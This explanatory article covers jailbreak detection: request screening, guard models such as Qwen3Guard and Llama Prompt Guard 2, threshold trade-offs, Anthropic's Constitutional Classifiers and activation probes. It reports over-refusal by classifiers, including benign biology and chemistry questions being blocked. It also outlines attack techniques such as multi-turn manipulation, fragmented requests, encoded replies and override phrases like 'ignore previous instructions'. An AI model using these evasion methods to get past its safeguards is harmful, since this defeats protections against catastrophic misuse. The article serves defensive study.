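# Detecting jailbreaks before an AI system answers, with request screening and baselines of normal conversation

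## What does it mean to check a request before the model answers?

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards and obtains help it should refuse. Developers worry most about a fairly short list of misuses, with help towards biological or chemical weapons and serious cyberattacks near the top. To safeguard a commercial chatbot, the developer trains the model to decline certain requests and uses separate software to inspect what users send and what the model writes. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a 2026 survey by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, lists this kind of monitoring as one of five current practices. The others are filtering the training data, further training the finished model, controlling who gets access, and running evaluations before release.

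Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wrote in its announcement *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks. So services also look for jailbreak attempts, and the earliest they can do this is after the user sends a request and before the model starts to answer. A pre-response check is a decision at that point about whether to answer at all.

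A turn is one user message together with the model's reply, and a conversation is a sequence of turns. In *Conf-Guard*, a system for halting conversations that become jailbreaks, Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) write a conversation as (X₁, Y₁, X₂, Y₂, …), where each X is a user message and each Y is the reply to it. The first jailbreaks used a single message. Better training made those less effective, so attackers began steering models towards harmful answers over several turns, each of which may look harmless alone. A detector that reads only the fifth message may find a short request for more detail, without the four earlier turns that show what the request is about.

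### One message, three chances to judge it

Suppose a customer types a question into a shop's online assistant, and the shop rents both the model and the filter from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the filter first checks the message against the shop's rules. If the message breaks a rule, the customer gets a prewritten notice instead of an answer. Otherwise, the model answers, and the filter checks the reply before releasing it, masking parts of it or replacing it. The shop pays only for the first check if the filter blocks the message, but if it blocks the reply, the shop pays for both checks and for an answer the customer never sees. The service can still examine the record of the conversation after the customer receives the reply.

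A check made before the model answers can use everything available except the new reply. Zhang and colleagues call this the "prompt-only" setting, a slightly misleading name because their method can use the whole earlier conversation, including the model's replies. Those replies help reveal gradual manipulation because they show how far the model has already gone along with it. Not every service uses them. AWS lets an operator evaluate only the user's input, without the conversation history, and most of the guard models (separate models that label requests or replies as safe or unsafe) in Zhang and colleagues' experiments could take only one turn at a time.

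If a pre-response check catches an attack, the model never writes any harmful text. The check delays the first word of the answer, but the service can shorten the delay by letting the model start writing while the check runs. In *DoubtProbe* (2026), a defence that analyses only the request, the service withholds the model's text until the check finishes. The delay then depends mainly on the slower of the two processes rather than on their combined time. The user sees no more than if the check had run first, but the service uses computation on text it may discard.

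An agent, meaning a model that can use tools such as email or a command line, may do something irreversible before the check finishes, and withholding its text won't undo that. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers who build agents, therefore advises making the model wait for the check when starting would be too costly or risky. OpenAI's JavaScript toolkit nonetheless runs the check and the model in parallel by default, and OpenAI warns that in this mode the model may already have run tools when the check flags a request.

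Some harmful requests look harmless, so a check made before the model answers can miss them. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) describes a first design in which a classifier sorted requests and only the suspicious ones received any protection. Of 300 harmful requests from a standard test set, the classifier cleared 116 as safe. The final design protects every request and adds a review of the finished reply. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem at Anthropic, where attackers scattered fragments of a harmful request through a long, innocent-looking text. Such attacks often became detectable only after the model had begun to respond, because the reply put the fragments back together.

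A check that runs while the model is writing can catch that. It covers the request, the history and the reply so far, so an exchange classifier (one that judges the reply together with the request) can recognise coded language that looks innocent by itself. The check must run repeatedly as the text grows, and the operator must decide what the user sees in the meantime. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* (2026) describes two modes. By default, the service scans each chunk of text before sending it, which slows the reply. In the other mode, it sends chunks immediately and scans them in the background, so unsuitable text may appear on the screen before the filter cuts off the rest. Voice services face the same choice but can tolerate less delay. OpenAI checks what users and its GPT-Live models say during the conversation, and the system can interrupt a reply to play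 a spoken safety message.

Checks made after the model answers don't delay the user, and they can draw on the most information, since they can compare whole conversations. OpenAI runs automated systems over use of its GPT-5.6 models to find unsafe patterns that would not be clear from any single moment. These checks come too late to stop the answer, but they can help prevent the next one. GovAI's *Preventing AI Misuse* lists warnings, reduced access and bans for users whose requests the filters repeatedly block, and adds that the record of misuse can reveal weaknesses in the other safeguards. It also notes that these checks reduce privacy, because a person or a system has to read what users wrote.

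### Sensitive, harmful or evasive

Checking a message can mean answering any of three questions about it, and much confusion comes from answering one in place of another.

One check is whether the topic is sensitive. A question about which common painkillers are dangerous to take together counts as sensitive because it concerns poisoning, but the person asking almost certainly wants to treat a headache safely.

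A check can test whether a request is harmful. For example, a user might ask for a text message that appears to come from a neighbour's bank, to trick the neighbour into revealing a PIN. The model should refuse, even though banking is an ordinary topic and the user hasn't disguised anything.

Request screening can check whether the user is trying to get around the safeguards. A user can do this without asking for anything harmful, for example by telling the chatbot that its rules are off for today and then asking for a pancake recipe.

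The jailbreaks that matter combine evasion with a harmful request, and a request's topic is a poor indicator of either. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* recounts how, in June 2026, a journalist using Claude Fable 5 was moved to a less capable model just for asking "What is protein?" Anthropic had deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, expecting many false alarms, because it judged that misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

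The form of a request is also an unreliable sign of a jailbreak. People often use role-play in harmless requests as well as in jailbreaks. *SelfGuard* (2026), a detector for models that take both images and text, wrongly flagged 15 of 218 harmless role-play prompts, while JailDAM, a comparison method, flagged 74. Microsoft's filtering service uses one set of classifiers to grade violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm by severity, and a separate, optional classifier to detect jailbreak risk.

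Some requests can't be judged from their words alone, however well a system reads them. Wybitul (2025) points out in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* that the same request can be harmless or harmful depending on who made it and why, so a system that judges only content will refuse some legitimate users and let some harmful requests through. For example, breaking into a computer network is a crime, but companies also hire security testers to do it. Anthropic says the difference lies in who is doing such work and under what authorisation. It expects to block this work for everyone on Fable 5 until it can better limit access to people it knows to be legitimate.

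### The two kinds of error

Most detectors produce a risk score rather than a yes or no. The score measures how strongly the conversation so far looks like a jailbreak attempt, and the operator picks a threshold, the score at which the system acts. Higher means riskier here, though Zhang and colleagues use the opposite scale. Two rates measure the system's errors. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that get through the safeguard under test, and the false refusal rate is the share of benign requests, or of benign conversations, that the safeguard stops.

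The example below uses 100 invented conversations, 80 benign and 20 attacks, each with a risk score from 0 to 100. Each row applies a different threshold to the same scores from the same detector.

| Threshold | Benign conversations stopped (of 80) | Attacks missed (of 20) | False refusal rate, per conversation | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 16 | 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 50 | 8 | 4 | 10% | 20% |
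| 70 | 4 | 9 | 5% | 45% |
| 90 | 0 | 16 | 0% | 80% |

Lowering the threshold from 50 to 30 catches three more attacks but also stops eight more innocent people. Raising it from 50 to 70 spares four innocent people but lets five more attacks through. The right threshold depends on how bad a missed attack would be, how much a wrongful stop harms the user, and the base rate of attacks, which make up far less than a fifth of real traffic.

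Anthropic says it sets its cybersecurity classifiers to flag some requests that it knows are probably benign, and calls this extra coverage a "safety margin". It made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. After researchers at Amazon found a way past the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It said the new classifier would also flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

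Commercial filters offer the same choice as a setting, sometimes with confusing labels. In AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, a filter strength of "high" means a low threshold, so the filter blocks even content that it classifies as harmful with low confidence. Operators can first run a setting in a mode that blocks nothing, to see what it would have blocked.

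Moving a threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Reducing both requires a system that is better at telling the two groups apart. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improves on GPT-5.6 Sol in both respects, with safer handling of unsafe requests and fewer needless refusals, though this concerns the model's own behaviour and not a separate detector.

Error rates from different sources are hard to compare, because some count requests and others count conversations. Suppose a filter wrongly stops 1% of benign messages. In a conversation of 20 messages, if the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful stop is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Real mistakes cluster (a nurse who asks about overdoses all afternoon may set off the filter repeatedly), so the true figure would probably be lower, but it could still be many times 1%. Cunningham and colleagues report a refusal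 rate of 0.05% of production traffic for their final system, which they ran in the background. Zhang and colleagues count benign conversations halted, and compare detectors at a rate of 5%. The hundredfold difference between these rates doesn't measure how much better the first system is, because the unit, the traffic and the kinds of harm all differ.

Figures for successful attacks also need careful interpretation. Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack one of their systems and recorded 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries. Each was an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. This figure measures how often queries led to the discovery of a serious vulnerability, and it is of little use for estimating how often an attack works once somebody has found it.

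Even a single paper can count successful attacks in more than one way. Zhang and colleagues tested attack prompts written by people, with the threshold set so that the system halted 5% of benign conversations. When the detector could read each reply before the user did, 19.8% of attacks produced a jailbroken reply that reached the user. When it had to decide from the prompt and the history, 61.6% of attacks got a malicious prompt past it. Some of that gap comes from deciding before there is a reply to read. Some comes from the second count including malicious prompts that got past the detector even though the model may have refused to answer them. With an automated attacker built on GPT models, the two figures were 3.8% and 1.9%, so checking before the model answers does not always give the higher figure.

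### Why a record of normal conversation might help

A baseline of normal conversation is a description of benign conversations against which a service compares a new one. One reason to have one is that studying known attacks may not prepare a service for new ones. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), detection accuracy fell from 91% on prompts from a public collection to 24% on newly written ones. Novelty alone may not explain the whole drop, because the new prompts were also subtler, using plausible professional pretexts where the public ones asked outright. A new technique is missing from any list of known attacks, but it may still look unlike anything that ordinary users write. Benign conversations are also easier to collect, because a chatbot's developer gets them through normal use, as Zhang and colleagues note,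 whereas somebody has to produce attacks on purpose. Their system treats a message as more suspicious the further it lies from the most similar benign ones on file, and combining that signal with existing guard models lowered the false refusal rate per conversation. However, this approach can treat harmless messages as suspicious because they are unusual, and it can miss attacks that a patient attacker has written to look ordinary.

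## How does a classifier judge a single request?

Early filters blocked any message that contained a word or phrase from a list written by the operator. This catches a user who names a nerve agent or pastes in a well-known jailbreak prompt. It misses anyone who describes the same thing in other words, and it blocks a student who names the nerve agent in a history essay.

Another early filter measured how improbable a message looked to a language model. Such a model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. Perplexity combines these probabilities into one number for a message of n tokens:

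perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

If a language model gives every token in a request a probability of 1/20, the request's perplexity is 20. Ordinary prose has low perplexity, and random characters have high perplexity. A perplexity filter was therefore well suited to an attack published in 2023, in which a program added apparent gibberish to a harmful request and adjusted it until the target model complied. But Kim, Derakhshan and Harris point out in *Robust Safety Classifier Against Jailbreaking Attacks* (2024) that such filters often work only against particular kinds of attack. An attacker who writes a role-play scenario or a plausible professional pretext uses fluent language, so the request's perplexity is about the same as an innocent one's.

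Kim and colleagues dealt with the gibberish by training a small classifier to ignore it. They added random strings to the ends of its training examples, so that the strings told the classifier nothing about whether a message was safe. They measured the result with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged messages that really are unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe messages that the classifier flags):

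F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect classifier scores 100. When the test messages contained random strings, an older classifier's score fell from 70.5 to 47.2, while the classifiers trained on such strings lost at most 0.2 points.

### How developers train a guard model

Most current request screening uses guard models. These usually start as general language models, which can already recognize the same request in different wordings. The developer then trains them to apply a particular policy.

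A classifier needs a policy before it can judge a request. Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models from Alibaba, follows a policy with nine categories, including violence, self-harm and leaks of personal information. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the "jailbreak" category covers explicit attempts to override a model's instructions and applies only to requests. The policy grades content as safe, unsafe or "controversial", which means that its harmfulness depends on the context or on who is judging.

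Next, the developer needs labelled examples. The Qwen team collected more than 1.19 million, about two-fifths of them requests and the rest replies. Some of the requests came in pairs with similar wording, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", to keep the model from treating the word "make" as a warning sign. The team had several Qwen models vote on the labels, because labelling all the examples by hand would have been slow. The resulting labels scored above 90 on F1 against a set that people had labelled. A guard model trained this way can still learn mistakes that the voting models share.

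To find controversial examples, the team split the data in half and trained a strict model and a lenient one on the first half. They ran both on the second half and marked an example as controversial when the two disagreed. Then they swapped the halves and did it again. Each model's strictness depended on the mix of safe and unsafe examples in its training data. In an early experiment, doubling the share of safe examples made a model pass borderline cases it had previously flagged.

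The third step is fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on examples of one task. Each example contains the instructions, the policy and a conversation, followed by the correct label. Training adjusts the model to give the correct label a higher probability. When a real request arrives, the service puts it into the same format and the model produces a label.

The service can turn the probabilities behind that label into a risk score. ShieldGemma, a guard model from Google, answers "Yes" or "No" to whether a request breaks the policy. *DARWIN* (2026), a study that tested six guard models against evolving attacks, flags a request if ShieldGemma gives "Yes" the higher probability. An operator can calculate a score as p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No)). If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" has 0.2, the score is 0.75. Choosing the more probable answer is the same as setting a threshold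 of 0.5 for this score. For the other five guard models, *DARWIN* reads only the label that the model writes, which doesn't show how close the decision was.

### Choosing the threshold

Zhang and colleagues note that developers often keep a threshold of 0.5 without checking it against data. *PGuard* (2026), a guardrail for text and images, uses a better method, choosing the threshold with labelled examples kept out of training.

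A guard model can be good at ranking requests by risk and still give misleading scores. If its scores were well calibrated, about 80% of the requests that scored 0.8 would be unsafe. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compared Qwen3Guard with its own model, LLaDA-Guard. Qwen3Guard was the best of all the models at ranking, but its probabilities were less reliable than LLaDA-Guard's, and its F1 scores were lower on two well-known collections of requests. When scores are poorly calibrated, a threshold that works well on one set of requests may work badly on another.

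Test sets also differ in what they label unsafe. Qwen3Guard has a strict setting, which treats controversial requests as unsafe, and a loose one, which treats them as safe. On the ToxicChat test set, the largest version scores 68.9 in the strict setting and 82.8 in the loose one. On Aegis, whose labels follow a stricter policy, it scores 91.4 in the strict setting and 76.0 in the loose one. The Qwen team found that labels were less consistent across test sets for requests than for replies. They suggest that some test sets label borderline requests safe on the assumption that the model will answer them safely, while others label any risky request unsafe. An operator who screens requests before the model answers also has to decide whether to let borderline ones through.

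Qwen3Guard's headline average of 90.0 on English requests therefore needs some care, because it uses whichever setting does better on each test. An operator has to pick a setting without knowing how an outside judge would label the traffic. Either setting alone averages about 86, slightly below the 87.0 that the same report gives for PolyGuard, an older competitor.

### What current guard models label

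Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2 has a much narrower task than Qwen3Guard. According to *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, it flags only explicit attempts to override a model's instructions, whether or not the request is harmful or the attempt is likely to work. It should therefore flag the user who switches off the chatbot's rules to get a pancake recipe, but pass the one who openly asks for help stealing a neighbour's PIN. In the developer guide *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a simple greeting scores 0.001 and a demand to ignore previous instructions scores 1.000.

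The model reads at most 512 tokens at a time, so Meta advises developers to split longer messages and scan the pieces in parallel. A piece that looks harmless on its own could get through.

Meta's tests also show that a classifier can do well on a common overall measure, the AUC, and still miss most attacks when few false refusals are allowed. The AUC is the chance that a classifier gives a random attack a higher score than a random benign prompt. The first Prompt Guard had an AUC of 0.987 but caught only 21.2% of attacks when its threshold was set to falsely refuse 1% of benign prompts. The larger version of Prompt Guard 2 had an AUC of 0.998 and caught 97.5% at the same false refusal rate. Meta attributes the improvement to a change in training that discourages the model from fitting too closely to the benign examples it has seen. These results come from Meta's private test set, and Meta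 warns that attackers may design prompts specifically to evade the model.

Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, which the chipmaker NVIDIA released in June 2026, judges whether a request or a reply is harmful. It can also apply a policy that the operator supplies. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) describes the input as a single request, with an optional image and an optional reply. To estimate false alarms, NVIDIA tested the model on three sets of questions about images and documents, which it assumed were all harmless. The model flagged between 0.1% and 6% of them.

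Several newer guard models are also small. Shieldstral, which the French company Mistral released in August 2026, has 3.8 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), according to Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0* (2026). It answers a yes-or-no question that the operator writes, such as whether a text promotes violence against a protected group. *DT-Guard* (2026) describes a model with 4 billion parameters, trained on examples that include labels for the user's intent. That model averaged 88.6 on requests, against 85.2 for the largest Qwen3Guard.

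| Guard model | Parameters | What it labels | Does it accept earlier turns? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6, 4 or 8 billion | Harmful requests and replies, with jailbreak attempts as one category | Yes, as context for the latest message |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 22 or 86 million | Explicit attempts to override instructions | It takes one text of up to 512 tokens, with no separate place for history |
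| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | 4 billion | Harmful requests and replies, under NVIDIA's policy or the operator's | NVIDIA describes input of one request, with an optional image and reply |
| Shieldstral | 3.8 billion | Whatever the operator's yes-or-no question asks about | Mistral describes input of a request, a reply or a pair of the two |

A guard model that accepts earlier turns may still be bad at spotting gradual manipulation if its training examples included none.

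### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

The guard models above cover many kinds of harm. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong, Mu and colleagues, January 2025) describes a system that focuses on a few catastrophic ones, such as chemical weapons. The system is meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get detailed answers to nearly all the harmful questions in a field. Someone trying to make a weapon would need help with many steps, and a universal jailbreak would save them from finding a new trick for each one.

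The team started with a "constitution", a written list of what the classifiers should allow and forbid. In the chemical weapons version, the forbidden list includes obtaining restricted chemicals and scaling up their production. The allowed list includes school chemistry, common medicines, and everyday requests such as gardening advice. The allowed list also includes making counterfeit money and other crimes unrelated to chemical weapons. The team left those to the model's own training so that the classifiers could focus on a single danger.

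A language model without safety training then wrote requests and replies for each item on both lists. The team removed any refusals from the replies. To add variety, they used software to reword the examples, translate them and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also added harmless requests from contractors to reduce false alarms.

Robustness fell sharply when the team trained the classifiers without the examples generated from the allowed list, even though they kept the contractors' requests. The team thinks the classifiers learn the boundary between harmless and harmful requests from the allowed list. Classifiers that make fewer mistakes on harmless requests can use a stricter threshold without blocking more innocent users.

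The team used these examples to train separate input and output classifiers. The input classifier processes the conversation in a template that ends mid-sentence, and completes the sentence by labelling the conversation harmful or harmless. It also blocks attempts to set up a code, because the output classifier receives only the reply and could miss harmful content written in a code the user explained earlier. After each token, the output classifier estimates how likely the full reply is to be harmful, and the service stops the reply if that estimate crosses the threshold.

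In a bounty programme, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get a prototype to answer ten forbidden questions, and none found a universal jailbreak. However, the prototype was impractical because it would have refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

The team also replayed a sample of the participants' attacks against different versions of the prototype. About 14% succeeded when the model had only its ordinary safety training. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. So most of the improvement came from the input classifier, which checks a request before the model answers, though at a threshold that no commercial service could accept.

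For the improved version, Anthropic expanded the allowed list and built the classifiers from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The team tried many pairs of thresholds and chose the pair that caught the most attacks while keeping false refusals within set limits. They then tested the system with 10,000 computer-generated attack prompts. Attacks succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. The classifiers increased computing by 23.7% compared with running the model alone. They also raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, which was not a statistically significant increase.

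People who ask about chemistry would notice the classifiers more. In a set of chemistry conversations with a public chatbot, the classifiers blocked 3.4% in addition to those the model refused. They wrongly flagged 26% of questions from a graduate-level chemistry test but 1.5% from an easier one. Larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes, which suggests that the mistakes came partly from limited knowledge of chemistry.

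The 4.4% figure has limits too. A program wrote the attacks in advance, and they all sought answers to the same ten questions about chemical weapons. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration version. It resisted for five days, but by the end of the seventh day four participants had passed all eight levels, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. Some successful attackers replaced dangerous words with innocent ones, which also defeats a word list. The demonstration made attacks easier by giving participants automatic feedback on their answers, and Anthropic didn't update the classifiers during the demonstration. Constitutional Classifiers++, by Cunningham and colleagues, has since replaced this system.

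### Asking a general model to judge

An operator can also ask a general language model whether a message looks like a jailbreak, instead of training a classifier. OpenAI's open-source guardrails include a check that works this way. According to OpenAI's *Jailbreak Detection*, the check looks for manipulation, such as deceptive role-play or a gradual build-up over several messages, rather than harmful content in general. Operators therefore need a separate filter for undisguised harmful requests.

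The operator chooses which model acts as the judge. By default, the judge reads up to ten turns of the conversation. It reports whether it found a jailbreak attempt and its confidence from 0 to 1. The check triggers if the confidence reaches the operator's threshold, which is 0.7 in OpenAI's example. The judge can also explain its decision, but OpenAI recommends turning this off in live services to save time and money.

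This confidence is a number the judge writes, not a probability calculated from the possible answers, and it can be a poor basis for a threshold. OpenAI tested several judges on 4,000 conversations, half of them attacks. With the threshold set to stop 1% of benign conversations, GPT-4.1 caught every attack, but the default judge, GPT-4.1 mini, caught none.

GPT-4.1 mini could catch 90% of attacks with 97% precision. Catching 95% would have reduced precision to 50%, which is no better than flagging every conversation in a test where half are attacks. This is probably because the judge gives most conversations one of a few confidence values, so moving the threshold changes either no classifications or many at once.

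GPT-4.1's perfect score probably also overstates how well it would detect jailbreaks in real use. OpenAI used GPT-4.1 to write the benign conversations, by expanding single harmless requests into five turns, and took the attacks from existing collections. Real users' conversations are less tidy, and new attacks may differ from the ones in those collections.

Sharma and colleagues compared their trained classifiers with judges of this kind. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a description of the task, either alone, with an instruction to reason first, or with 32 worked examples. The trained classifiers stopped more attacks than any of these judges and caused a smaller rise in refusals. They also used less computing power, partly because they ran on a smaller model. More examples generally improved a judge's results but made its prompt longer.

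### Cost, delay and changes of policy

The methods differ widely in speed. On an NVIDIA A100 processor, the smaller version of Llama Prompt Guard 2 checks 512 tokens in 19 milliseconds, and the larger version takes 92. OpenAI's judge takes a median of 1.5 seconds with GPT-4.1 mini and 7.4 seconds with GPT-5. These measurements cover different texts and equipment, but a user would notice a wait of several seconds before every reply. Turning off the judge's explanation reduced the median delay by 40% on average. Some guard models allow a similar saving, including YuFeng-XGuard, another model from Alibaba. It gives its decision before its explanation, so *DARWIN* used only the decision.

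Any check takes more compute when the conversation is long. In a sample of Claude.ai traffic that Sharma and colleagues used to estimate compute overhead, the average input was about 19,300 tokens and the average reply about 600. The input classifier therefore read roughly 32 times as much text as the output classifier, and it accounted for nearly all of the 23.7% increase in compute. A prompted judge also has to read these long inputs, and it usually runs on a larger model. Reading only the latest turns saves compute but can leave out the start of an attack.

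Prompted judges are the easiest to change. If an operator wants to allow questions about lock-picking, they can edit the instructions, and the new policy applies to the next message. With a conventional guard model, they would need new labelled examples and another round of training. With the constitutional method, the developer edits the lists and generates new examples without labelling them by hand, but still has to retrain the classifiers.

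Some newer guard models can follow a changed policy without retraining. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two, with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, that read the operator's policy each time they judge a message. Operators can also choose how much reasoning the models do. Shieldstral also works from a written policy, and according to Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026), it runs on a single graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory. In NVIDIA's example for Nemotron, the default policy would treat a question about using supplements to lower cholesterol as unsafe, but an operator can supply a policy that allows general health advice.

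A classifier can apply a policy poorly even when the policy is easy to edit. NVIDIA tested Nemotron on policies for different kinds of business, with and without having the model reason before deciding. Reasoning raised the score for a game developer's policy from 0.72 to 0.83 but lowered the score for a film producer's from 0.86 to 0.73. An operator who changes the policy therefore needs to test the new version on labelled examples from their own service.

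## How can every request be checked at low cost?

No classifier can judge something that isn't in the text it receives. If an attacker scatters fragments of a harmful request, a classifier could try to put them together before the model does, but in hard cases it would have to be about as capable as the model it protects. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that checking everything with a comparably capable model could double the cost.

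The harm can also depend on how the model answers. If a user asks for the next chapter of a novel about a chemist, the model might write about the chemist's divorce, or it might include a working recipe for a nerve agent. A service that screens only the request has to block both or allow both.

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers checked requests and replies separately. Attackers got past them by splitting up their requests and having the model disguise its replies, for example in code.

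These disguises make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two of them on Claude Opus 4 using graduate-level science questions. The model answered 74.2% correctly without a disguise, 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. A recipe with mistakes in it is of little use to an attacker, but the gap between the two disguises suggests that an attacker could find a third that reduces accuracy less.

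### Judging the reply together with the request

Constitutional Classifiers++, which Anthropic described in January 2026, began by replacing the input classifier with an exchange classifier, which scores the request before the model answers, then scores the reply in batches of tokens as the model writes. The classifier reuses its computations on earlier text, so each new batch adds fairly little work.

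The team ran the classifier they had trained to screen requests, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, on the replies as well, so they didn't need a new training method. This raised the safeguards' computing costs by 50%, because the older design had used a smaller model to check replies.

To compare the two designs, Anthropic offered outside testers up to tens of thousands of dollars for attacks that worked on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted as detailed if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. A serious vulnerability again meant detailed answers to more than five of the eight questions.

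The testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against the separate classifiers (about 1.9 per 100,000) and 2 in 226,000 attempts against the exchange classifier (about 0.9 per 100,000). Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions, and the testers reported spending an average of 27 hours finding each. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find.

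These counts are too small to be strong evidence that the newer system is better. At the older system's rate, 226,000 attempts would have produced about four serious vulnerabilities. If attempts are independent, a system with the same rate would still produce two or fewer about a fifth of the time. The two systems also protected different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4, though the team thinks this made little difference because robustness depends mostly on the classifiers.

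### Reusing the model's own computations

A separate classifier repeats much of the work the protected model has already done. To process a token, the model passes it through a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. The model normally uses these numbers to choose its next token and then discards them. A probe is a small classifier that uses the activations to estimate whether the text is harmful.

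The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

Here the a's are the activations at one token, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The total, z, is known as a logit and can be any number. The sigmoid function turns it into a score between 0 and 1:

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a logit of 3 gives about 0.95, and a logit of −3 gives about 0.05. The probe makes a new estimate at every token, and the protected model doesn't change.

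Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much computation screening takes, using Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. They assume a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. A probe on all the layers needs one multiplication and one addition for each activation, or about 377,000 operations per token (2 × 46 × 4,096). A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, over 20,000 times as many.

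### Training a probe to wait for the harm

A single token can produce a high score by accident. The team therefore trained the probe on the average logit over the latest 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

When the probe averages over a window of tokens, a word that happens to resemble something dangerous has little effect unless the tokens around it also look harmful. A window of sixteen tokens worked better than much shorter or longer ones. In use, the probe keeps a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because this requires storing only one number.

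The labels are a harder problem, because each training example is a complete exchange with one label, but the probe has to score every token. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph about laboratory safety. One continues harmlessly, and the other turns into instructions for making a weapon. If training gives every token the label of its exchange, the same opening appears in the training data once as harmless and once as harmful. The best the probe can do is score the opening at 0.5. A service that used this probe would treat many ordinary conversations as suspicious from the start.

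The team's solution was to count some tokens more than others when measuring the probe's mistakes. The usual measure of a mistake for this kind of task is binary cross-entropy. For a label y (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless) and a score p, it is:

BCE(y, p) = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

The team's loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is a weighted sum of these mistakes over the exchange:

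loss = Σₜ αₜ · BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), where αₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

The weights αₜ come from a softmax function, so they add up to 1 and the tokens with the highest logits get most of the weight. The constant τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on those tokens, and the team set it to 1.

In an invented harmful exchange with three positions, the averaged logits are −4, −4 and 2. The probe correctly scores the first two positions as harmless and the last as harmful. Averaging the losses at the three positions equally would give 2.7, mostly because of the two low scores. The softmax weights put over 99% of the weight on the last position, which reduces the loss to 0.15. The probe can therefore give a harmless opening low scores while adding little to the loss, provided that it gives a high score once the harm appears.

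If the same three logits came from a harmless exchange, the high score at the end would be a false alarm. The ordinary average would give a loss of 0.7, and the weighted average would give 2.1. This heavier penalty suits a check that runs during the reply, because a single alarm ends the reply.

Labelling smaller pieces of text can also teach a probe where the harm is. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, did this for Beam, a model from Reflection AI. They used a language model to divide each training conversation into passages and label each one. They then trained two sets of probes with softmax weights that differed only in whether the labels applied to passages or whole conversations. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes trained on passage labels scored 0.90 at picking out harmful requests, and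 those trained on conversation labels scored about 0.64. The probes trained on conversation labels were slightly better at deciding whether a conversation contained any harm. These conversations often ran to tens of thousands of tokens, so softmax weights may work better on the shorter exchanges that Anthropic used.

### How well the probe performs

Cunningham and colleagues tested a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with about 7,000 exchanges from people who tried to get help with weapons. They set the probe and two separate classifiers to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks. It did better than the smaller classifier and almost as well as the larger one, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe did worse when it used fewer layers, and when either the averaging or the softmax weights were removed.

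The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers. Setting all the detectors to the same refusal rate on general conversation doesn't guarantee the same rate on chemists' requests.

Combining the probe with the larger classifier stopped more attacks than either alone. It also worked better than combining the two separate classifiers, because the probe and the larger classifier agreed less than the two classifiers did in how they ranked attacks, so when one missed an attack, the other was more likely to catch it. The team chose how much weight to give each detector using the same exchanges on which they reported the results, which probably inflates the combination's results. The effect is likely to be small, because equal weights did nearly as well.

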